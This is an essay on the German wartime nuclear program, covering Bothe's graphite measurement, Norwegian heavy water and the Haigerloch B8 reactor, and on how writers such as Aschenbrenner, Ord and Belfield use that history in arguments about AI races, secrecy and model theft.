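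Wilhelm Hanle, who had given the Göttingen talk on a "uranium machine" in 1939, came close to the answer three months after Bothe's report. In April 1941 he found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms in the Siemens graphite, and calculated that 9 per million would explain the whole difference between Bothe's value for carbon and Heisenberg's. He suggested that some boron had escaped as boron monoxide, a gas that chemists had described only the previous October. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to 6 to 8 per million. When Park and colleagues simulated pure carbon with 7 parts per million of boron and a trace of cadmium, they got 7.7 mb, the same as their corrected version of Bothe's measurement, so the impurities account for the whole error without Heisenberg's air gaps.

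Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly, but the army did. Its February 1942 review mentioned the boron and accepted that carbon's true cross section was probably lower than Bothe's figure. It still ruled out graphite, because making purer carbon was "practically impossible".

Sources disagree about when Germany chose heavy water. Park and colleagues date the abandonment of graphite to this 1942 review, while the familiar account puts it in 1941, right after Bothe's experiment. Popp and colleagues say that the army chose heavy water in May 1940 because of Bothe's measurement, but he made that measurement eight months later, so the date and the reason can't both be right. The different dates may refer to different steps. Germany gained control of the Norwegian plant in spring 1940, when its scientists were still recommending carbon. Bothe's result then discouraged further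 work on graphite, and the review made the choice formal.

Bothe was right that the Siemens graphite was unsuitable, but he also wrote that carbon could hardly serve even if it were "completely free of mineral impurities", which removed the main reason to look for something purer. Popp and colleagues therefore go too far in calling his measurement "absolutely correct". In March 1940 Georg Joos had reported to the army that carbon made from sugar contained less than one boron atom per million, and had proposed making a few kilograms for testing. Such a sample might have shown that pure carbon absorbed far fewer neutrons than Bothe thought, although coke was the only economical raw material for making graphite by the tonne. In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant graphite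 made in hotter furnaces, which drive off other impurities but leave the boron.

### The same puzzle in America

Fermi's team was no better at measuring carbon. In April 1940 he and Herbert Anderson measured 3.0 mb in commercial graphite, which Park and colleagues think was close to the true value by accident. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 mb. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi tested the ash of graphite from the Speer Carbon Company and found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron content. His colleague Leo Szilard guessed that boron oxide had escaped with the smoke. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, replied that any such loss would be small, for much the same reason Bothe had given.

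The Americans solved the problem by finding a better raw material. Manufacturers make the purest bulk graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists from the American project visited Speer and learned that coke from the nearby Kendall Oil Company contained unusually little boron. In May 1942 a test assembly with Speer's new graphite reached a k of 0.995. National Carbon then used the same kind of coke, raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000°C, and produced the AGOT grade for Fermi's reactor. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940. After that Siemens turned increasingly to coke made from coal, which was less pure and also in demand from the steel industry.

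| Material | Absorption cross section (mb) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.2 |
| AGOT graphite | 4.1 |
| Speer graphite from Kendall coke | 4.5 |
| Other American graphites Fermi tested | 5.2–5.5 |
| Siemens electrographite | 7.7 |
| Höcker's limit for a carbon reactor, 1940 | 7.8 |

The graphite values are the ones Park and colleagues corrected with modern data, but Höcker's limit still rests on wartime data, so the Siemens graphite may have been slightly above or below the true limit. A reactor so close to the limit would have to be enormous, because the chain reaction could continue only if very few neutrons escaped through its surface. Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, defended Bothe's experiment and calculated that a reactor with his graphite was possible. Park and colleagues cite the same calculation to show that it would have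 been too much larger than Fermi's to be practical, and Fermi's already contained some 350 tonnes of graphite. The reactor could have been possible but too impractical to help wartime Germany.

A better figure for pure carbon might still have led the Germans to search harder. Fermi's lucky figure of 3.0 mb probably helped to keep graphite in favour at Columbia. But the American choice was not secure either, since in February 1941 Szilard thought that heavy water and beryllium looked more promising.

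### Heavy water from Norway

A heavy-water reactor needs much less uranium than a graphite one and is compact enough to put in a cavern, out of reach of bombs. But heavy water is hard to obtain, because it makes up only about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro collected it at Vemork, near Rjukan, as a by-product of splitting water to make hydrogen for fertilizer. According to the Nuclear Museum, the chemist Leif Tronstad and the plant's head, Jomar Brun, designed the heavy-water works in 1933. *An Early History of Heavy Water* notes that after Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, Norsk Hydro received no payment for what it produced.

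Popp and colleagues put Vemork's initial output at 10 kg a month. By the start of 1942 it had reached 100 kg a month, according to Hydro's own history, *1943 The heroes of Telemark*; the Nuclear Museum's figure of about 4 kg a day is slightly higher. Harteck's improved process eventually raised output to 180 kg a month. At 100 kg a month, Vemork would have needed about fifteen months to make the 1.5 tonnes used in the last German reactor, and more than five years to make the 6.3 tonnes held by CP-3, the first American heavy-water reactor. The army's 1942 review described new processes that could make many times the Norwegian output inside Germany, but large plants there would also have been exposed to bombing.

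On the night of 27 February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos climbed down an icy ravine, scaled the other side and blew up the heavy-water room at Vemork. Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage* reports that they destroyed the production equipment and more than 100 gallons (roughly 400 litres) of heavy water. Production later resumed. On 16 November, the Americans dropped more than 700 bombs on Vemork, but *The operations*, a page by the local industrial museum, NIA, reports that only about 18 hit the plant. The bombing killed 22 civilians, many of them women and children, and the Germans lost only about 60 kg of heavy water. But it persuaded them to move production to Germany, and saboteurs then sank the ferry *Hydro*, which was to carry the heavy water and equipment across Lake Tinn.

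### The Haigerloch reactor

The remaining heavy water went into experiments such as B8, at Haigerloch in spring 1945. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes 664 uranium cubes, each 5 cm across, hung on 78 wires in a tank of heavy water. The cubes came from Diebner's group, which had shown that they worked better than the plates Heisenberg's team had been using. A layer of Siemens graphite surrounded the tank. It was too impure to moderate a reactor but good enough to reflect escaping neutrons.

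For years the usual estimate of the reactor's k was about 0.86, from a 2009 simulation by Giacomo Grasso and colleagues. It seemed to match Heisenberg's report of a "multiplication factor" of 6.7. In a reactor below criticality, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, and a total of 6.7 gives a k of 0.85. Park, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8* that the match was a coincidence. Heisenberg's 6.7 was a ratio of neutron counts at two places outside the core, so the formula does not apply to it. The 2009 simulation also treated each chain of cubes as a uniform mixture of uranium, aluminium and heavy water. Solid lumps of uranium lose fewer neutrons to uranium-238 than such a mixture would, because their outer layers shield the inside from neutrons at the energies uranium-238 captures most readily.

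Park and colleagues get a k of 0.938 when they model the cubes separately. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, get 0.952 with different software. They still convert Heisenberg's 6.7 to 0.85 and cannot explain why it differs from their own result, but the difference would be explained if Park and colleagues are right about what he measured. *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025) solves Heisenberg's own equation for a cylinder and also puts the reactor very near criticality.

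Heisenberg claimed after the war that a little more uranium, or slightly less than 50% more heavy water, would have been enough to sustain a chain reaction. The simulations do not support him. Park, in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor*, found that adding 470 cubes to the same tank would have lowered k slightly, because the cubes were already too close together for the heavy water between them to slow the neutrons enough. In the later study, the smallest practical design needed about 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water, while Haigerloch had 664 cubes and 1,400 litres. Germany had made enough uranium metal for 2,374 cubes, but only 2,643 litres of heavy water. Wiesenmüller and colleagues also find that heavy water was the limiting factor, and that the reactor needed almost two and a half times the amount available. This agrees with the later study's estimate if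 "available" means the heavy water at Haigerloch.

On these figures, Germany as a whole was short by about 750 litres of heavy water, or some eight months of production at the early-1942 rate. The attacks in Norway may therefore have prevented Germany from building a self-sustaining reactor, but that reactor would not have been enough for a bomb, which required a far more powerful one.

### Could Germany have built a bomb?

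A reactor for making plutonium needed far more material. The American X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, which ran at up to 4 megawatts, used more than 600 tonnes of graphite and 100 tonnes of uranium metal. Popp and colleagues put Germany's wartime production of uranium metal at 13.7 tonnes, and Park and colleagues count only 5.5 tonnes for reactor experiments. Good graphite would have ended Germany's dependence on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, but a graphite reactor would have needed much more uranium than Germany had.

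Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's costs and schedule to ask what Germany could have built. They rule out a uranium bomb. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars. At the exchange rate they use, that is one and a half times the cost of the V-2 programme; they say three times, which must be a slip. Plants of that size would also have been easy targets for bombers.

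Plutonium would have been cheaper. The American reactors and chemical plants at Hanford cost about 390 million dollars, roughly half as much as the V-2. Time was a tighter limit than money. German scientists could have known about plutonium from June 1940, and to change the war they would have needed several bombs by about the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944. That left four years to work out bomb theory, increase uranium and heavy-water production enormously, and learn the chemistry of an element they had never seen. Copenhagen's cyclotron could have made the first samples, but Heisenberg had helped to block a plan to bring it to Germany. The reactors and the plants for separating plutonium would probably have had to be underground. Plutonium from a reactor also contains an isotope that releases stray neutrons, so a bomb has to compress its core extremely fast or it will go off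 too early and waste most of its material. German engineers had useful experience with shaped explosives, but achieving this compression was the hardest problem at Los Alamos.

Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs were just possible, with a very low chance of success, if a large and well-organized effort had begun by about mid-1940. Even that estimate is generous, because their timetable allows for no major delays. In mid-1940, just after the defeat of France, such a weapon seemed unnecessary. Bothe did not test the Siemens graphite until January 1941.

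## How the case is used in arguments about AI races

Many writers on AI know the German project through one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes in *Richard Rhodes* (May 2023) that the book had become a cult classic among people working on AI, which Rhodes had not known. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), as did Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) and Haydn Belfield in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The three draw quite different advice from the book, but when they agree about Germany, they are often all repeating Rhodes's account, which he wrote before the British released the Farm Hall transcripts.

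### Rhodes on the German threat

Patel asked whether anyone would have built the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes thought it "essentially inevitable", though it would probably have come more slowly. Once news of fission was out, physicists in every country with the necessary industry began thinking about a weapon. The Americans hurried out of fear, because they knew chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and they had no spy who could report what the Germans had done since.

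Rhodes also told Patel that the Germans "never really figured out" how much material a bomb needed and kept thinking in terms of a reactor. Heisenberg's muddled calculation at Farm Hall supports this claim, although the German army had an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in 1942.

Rhodes's argument about graphite is weaker. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Richard Rhodes*, an oral history interview, he said that the graphite measurement "may have diverted the German bomb program" into building a power reactor. But Heisenberg had been working out reactor theory for the army since 1939, more than a year before Bothe tested the Siemens graphite, so the measurement could only have changed which moderator the Germans chose. Rhodes also said that the measurement led them to think a bomb needed several tons of enriched uranium. That doesn't follow either, because a bomb has no moderator.

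Rhodes made a firmer claim to another podcaster, Joseph Walker, in *Richard Rhodes*, saying the Germans "never figured that out", meaning the impurities in the graphite. Hanle did find the boron, though Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's finding. Rhodes came closer in the oral history when he guessed that "Perhaps their physicists didn't talk to their chemists".

In the interview's section on AI, Patel makes most of the comparisons. He likens Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, because both saw early where their field might lead. Rhodes agrees that AI will be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons" and says people have no idea what is coming. Rhodes draws no lesson for AI from the German failure.

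### Fermi's unpublished measurement

Szilard had kept the chain reaction secret since 1933. In early 1939, Ord recounts, he tried to stop Fermi and Joliot-Curie from publishing on whether fission could produce one. Fermi held back, but Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April, and by the end of April German scientists had alerted their government. Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement of graphite and another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a letter on how to turn uranium-238 into a new nuclear explosive. But within weeks the Germans got much of Turner's idea from a paper by McMillan and Abelson.

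Aschenbrenner writes that because Fermi kept his graphite result secret, the Germans had nothing to check Bothe's figure against. They turned to heavy water, which he calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort". He concludes from this that AI laboratories must guard their algorithms, the technical ideas behind their models, as closely as defence secrets. He thought these ideas could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, and in 2024 he expected American laboratories to leak the most important ones to China within 12 to 24 months.

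The history supports him only if German physicists would have read Fermi's paper, trusted it over Bothe's, obtained graphite pure enough to act on it, and then gone on from a reactor to build a bomb.

The Germans might well have missed Fermi's graphite paper had it been published. Soviet physicists published accurate results on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and according to Ord the Germans do not appear to have noticed. Ord says they also appear to have missed McMillan and Abelson's paper in the same journal, but Popp and colleagues point out that the Germans did read it. Fermi already had a Nobel Prize, so a paper by him would also have been harder to overlook than one from the Soviet Union.

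The Germans would have learned little from trusting Fermi that they did not learn on their own. His figure matched Heisenberg's estimate, and by February 1942 the German army had come to doubt Bothe's value for carbon. It still ruled out graphite because it saw no practical way to make purer carbon.

Publishing Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons would not have given Germany graphite pure enough for a reactor. The Americans had the measurement in 1940 and still took more than a year to find the right coke for making the graphite. The most useful graphite secret would have been the name of the oil company that supplied the coke. Even with good graphite, Germany would have been short of uranium, and nobody there had worked out how a bomb would function. The claim that the missing publication doomed the German effort therefore fails, even if the rest of the argument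 is right.

Fermi's silence may still have delayed Germany's search for better graphite by a year. If he had published before January 1941, Bothe might have suspected his own sample instead of ruling out carbon altogether, and someone might have tested the sugar carbon that Georg Joos had proposed. Germany probably would not have found enough good graphite, but Szilard was right to ask Fermi not to publish, because he had no way of knowing that and silence did little more than annoy Fermi.

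In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Alex Wellerstein argues that Germany's lack of a bomb is weak evidence that the project stayed secret, since German spies might have learned something that nobody believed or passed on. He found almost nothing published on what the Axis powers knew.

The Soviet Union is a better example for Aschenbrenner's argument than Germany is, because leaked information did correct a Soviet mistake. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. They believed this until 1943, when spies reported that the British and Americans were planning reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then thought almost immediately of spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet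 programme one to two years.

Ord draws nearly the opposite lesson from this. Because key ideas leaked from wartime Los Alamos, he expects them to leak from AI developers too, between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer therefore cannot count on building powerful AI first and then using its lead to make the AI safe, so it has to do the safety research alongside. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be kept, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He reckons that research at 90 percent speed with the secrets kept is better than research at full speed with everything stolen.

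The German project suggests that the loss from secrecy could be higher than 10 percent. Secrecy inside the Uranium Club may have helped keep Hanle's result from Bothe. Rhodes told Patel that Oppenheimer saw this danger at Los Alamos and got General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to let the scientists there talk freely to one another behind a fence. That kept the work moving, but it also gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy on the staff, a great deal to pass on.

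### Many routes and one commitment

Ord lays out the requirements for a bomb as a tree, in which some branches need every item below them and others need only one. Any bomb required the basic physics, a major political commitment, and either uranium-235 or plutonium, each of which could be made in more than one way. Graphite was one of two moderators for one of two kinds of bomb, so losing it could stop a project only if the alternatives were also unavailable.

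The Americans also made a mistake when they gave up on centrifuges. Small teams got centrifuges to work after the war, and the machines turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as the other ways of enriching uranium. The mistake hardly mattered, because the Americans were building three other kinds of enrichment plant as well as the plutonium reactors. They dropped their uranium and plutonium bombs within three days of each other. Germany had a five-hundredth of the budget, so it had much less room for mistakes.

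An early start mattered less than one might expect. Germany had an army programme in September 1939, while the American effort spent three years under a slow committee. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed away a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. The American scientists did not see the report until Mark Oliphant came from the British programme to ask why nobody had replied. The United States spent about 15 million dollars before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the following three years. Ord's emphasis on commitment fits what Mark Walker says about the German state, as well as what Popp and his co-authors say.

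But Ord also treats the bomb as "something of a natural experiment", on the grounds that all five major powers attempted it. Germany doesn't fit that description well if it never started a bomb programme. Its case can show what happens when a country doesn't commit to building a bomb, but not which later step would have stopped a country that did. Ord's difficulty ratings also don't apply equally to every country. He calls acquiring graphite relatively easy, which was true for a country with the right petroleum coke. He also writes that the V-2 cost Germany more than the Manhattan Project cost the United States, but at the wartime exchange rate the V-2 cost less than half as much.

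In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When Patel asked about calls for a "Manhattan Project for X", Rhodes was doubtful. He said that in 1942 the basic science was already in hand and the remaining work was a vast piece of engineering, which is not true of most problems. People who think larger versions of current systems will be enough can apply the comparison to AI. It is harder for Aschenbrenner to make, because in 2024 he thought that simply enlarging the models would fail for lack of data and that the breakthroughs needed to get past this were still being worked on. Money can pay for many attempts at a breakthrough, as it did with enrichment, but it can't determine when one will happen.

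### A race against nobody

Belfield argues that the American bomb programme was "based on a mistake". The scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb believed they were racing Hitler, but by his account the Nazis decided against a large programme in June 1942. He attributes that decision to Hitler, although it came from the army's leaders and then from Speer. His sequence is about right. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, while the German army was still in charge of its own. The heavy spending began under Groves in September 1942, three months after Speer had concluded that no German bomb would arrive in time.

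Belfield's other example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. In both cases, he argues, the main result was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner. He thinks the atomic bomb might otherwise have come as much as ten years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have found it easier to agree on controls. This is compatible with Rhodes's view that somebody would have built the bomb eventually, but nobody can test whether it would have taken ten more years or whether controls would have been easier to agree on by then.

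He worries that people concerned about AI safety will one day back an American crash programme to beat a Chinese one that does not exist. He advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining a sprint, and distrusting secrecy, because it can keep false beliefs from being corrected.

The obvious reply is that the Allies could not have known that Germany would fail to produce a bomb. Fission was a German discovery and, as The New York Review of Books points out, the Allies also had evidence of German interest in heavy water. Otto Frisch later explained that the idea of a bomb was "reasonably obvious" and that some German had very probably had it too. Ord judges the race reasonable given what people knew at the time, even though American work may have slightly accelerated the German programme. A reader who replied to Belfield argued that even a modest chance of Hitler alone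 having the bomb can justify a large effort. Belfield had already conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante".

Another reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases in which a rival was overestimated. Belfield's own article mentions an error in the other direction, an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb when they needed four years. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as a cautionary tale and was making no claim about which mistake is more common. The argument is sound as a cautionary tale, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a given rival is to be imaginary.

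### What the Allies could have known

The usual reply understates how much the Allies knew about the German program. Rudolf Peierls went through German physics journals in the first years of the war, looking for the people a bomb project would need. Popp and colleagues quote his conclusion that Germany had "no crash program" and his remark that "my findings were reassuring" on the whole. Fuchs, who worked with him in Britain, examined a German paper on isotope separation, probably in late 1941. He found it of little practical value for a large plant but warned that it might be intended to mislead. In August 1942 the two men surveyed about six months of German publications and again found little cause for alarm.

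Popp and his co-authors also describe a letter that Oppenheimer wrote to a Manhattan Project security officer on 4 March 1944 about a German paper on the half-life of uranium-238. The paper had begun as a secret report in January 1942 and had just appeared in an ordinary journal. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were very far behind, but Oppenheimer cautioned that it might equally show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". The Allies also had Niels Bohr's recollections. Rhodes told Patel that Bohr brought a sketch by Heisenberg to Los Alamos after escaping from Denmark in 1943, and that the sketch made Hans Bethe ask whether the Germans meant to drop a reactor on them.

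None of this was proof, since an enemy can go on publishing in order to mislead, and Popp and colleagues say no prudent intelligence officer would have treated it as proof. Still, the clues pointed the same way for three years, and the Allies did surprisingly little to follow them up. Ord finds it puzzling that they put so much effort into sabotaging the Norwegian heavy water and apparently so little into spying on the project that used it. The Alsos mission only began searching in earnest after the Normandy landings. Belfield's argument is therefore weak for 1939 to 1941 and gets stronger with each year after that.

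The argument is strongest for the end of 1944, when people knew that Germany had abandoned its project and carried on anyway. Rhodes was wrong when he told Patel that the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in May 1945, on hearing that Germany had been defeated. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says he asked to leave towards the end of 1944, when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had doubted for some time that Germany could build a bomb first but, according to a recollection printed in *Joseph Rotblat*, stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

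Rotblat thought his colleagues stayed mostly out of scientific curiosity, though others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. When Joseph Walker asked Rhodes about this account, Rhodes called it "rather cruel". Rhodes had interviewed many of the senior people, and one, whose brother had died in the Battle of the Bulge, told him that every day of delay meant more deaths. Rhodes may well be right about their motives, but the war with Japan was a new reason for the work, and it replaced the German one almost immediately. Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that the fear of a German bomb was already easing in 1943, while many of the scientists began to worry about a postwar arms race. Rotblat could not argue the matter with his colleagues because the security chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss why he was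 leaving.

### Where AI differs

A half-finished bomb project gives a government nothing to use. Ord compares funding one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything, which is why the fact that a bomb was possible was such a valuable secret. With AI, everyone can see from companies' products that the technology works. Companies also sell each model and use the income to build the next, so they would compete with one another even if no foreign government took part. An American company that slowed down because China was not sprinting would still have American rivals.

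As of late 2026, China is openly building advanced AI, and its best publicly released models are some months behind the American ones. People can still be wrong about whether the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt at superintelligence, or would make one if the United States did not. Those are questions about intentions, and the Allies misjudged Germany's intentions in 1942.

The short gap also bears on secrecy. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could protect their ideas, and he wanted to use that lead to make AI safe. The lead has not appeared, possibly because of leaks, but published research or Chinese engineers reaching the same ideas independently could also explain it. The size of the gap alone cannot show which explanation is right, for much the same reason Wellerstein gives about Germany.

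Theft is a more serious problem for AI than it was for the bomb, because a trained model is a file and a thief who copies it has the finished product. Running the model on a large scale still takes many chips. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make the plutonium before its first test in 1949. On this point, Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI models is stronger than the history he uses to support it, since German physicists who learned Fermi's figure would still have had to build a reactor.

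Physical inputs may be easier to watch. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Rhodes says Groves set out to trace the uranium ore that had been in Belgium at the start of the war, because if he could account for all of it, the Germans could not have used it in a bomb. Belfield suggests tracking computing power in a similar way, along with government spending and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Counting chips would be less informative than counting ore, because a bomb needs a fixed minimum of material, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI.
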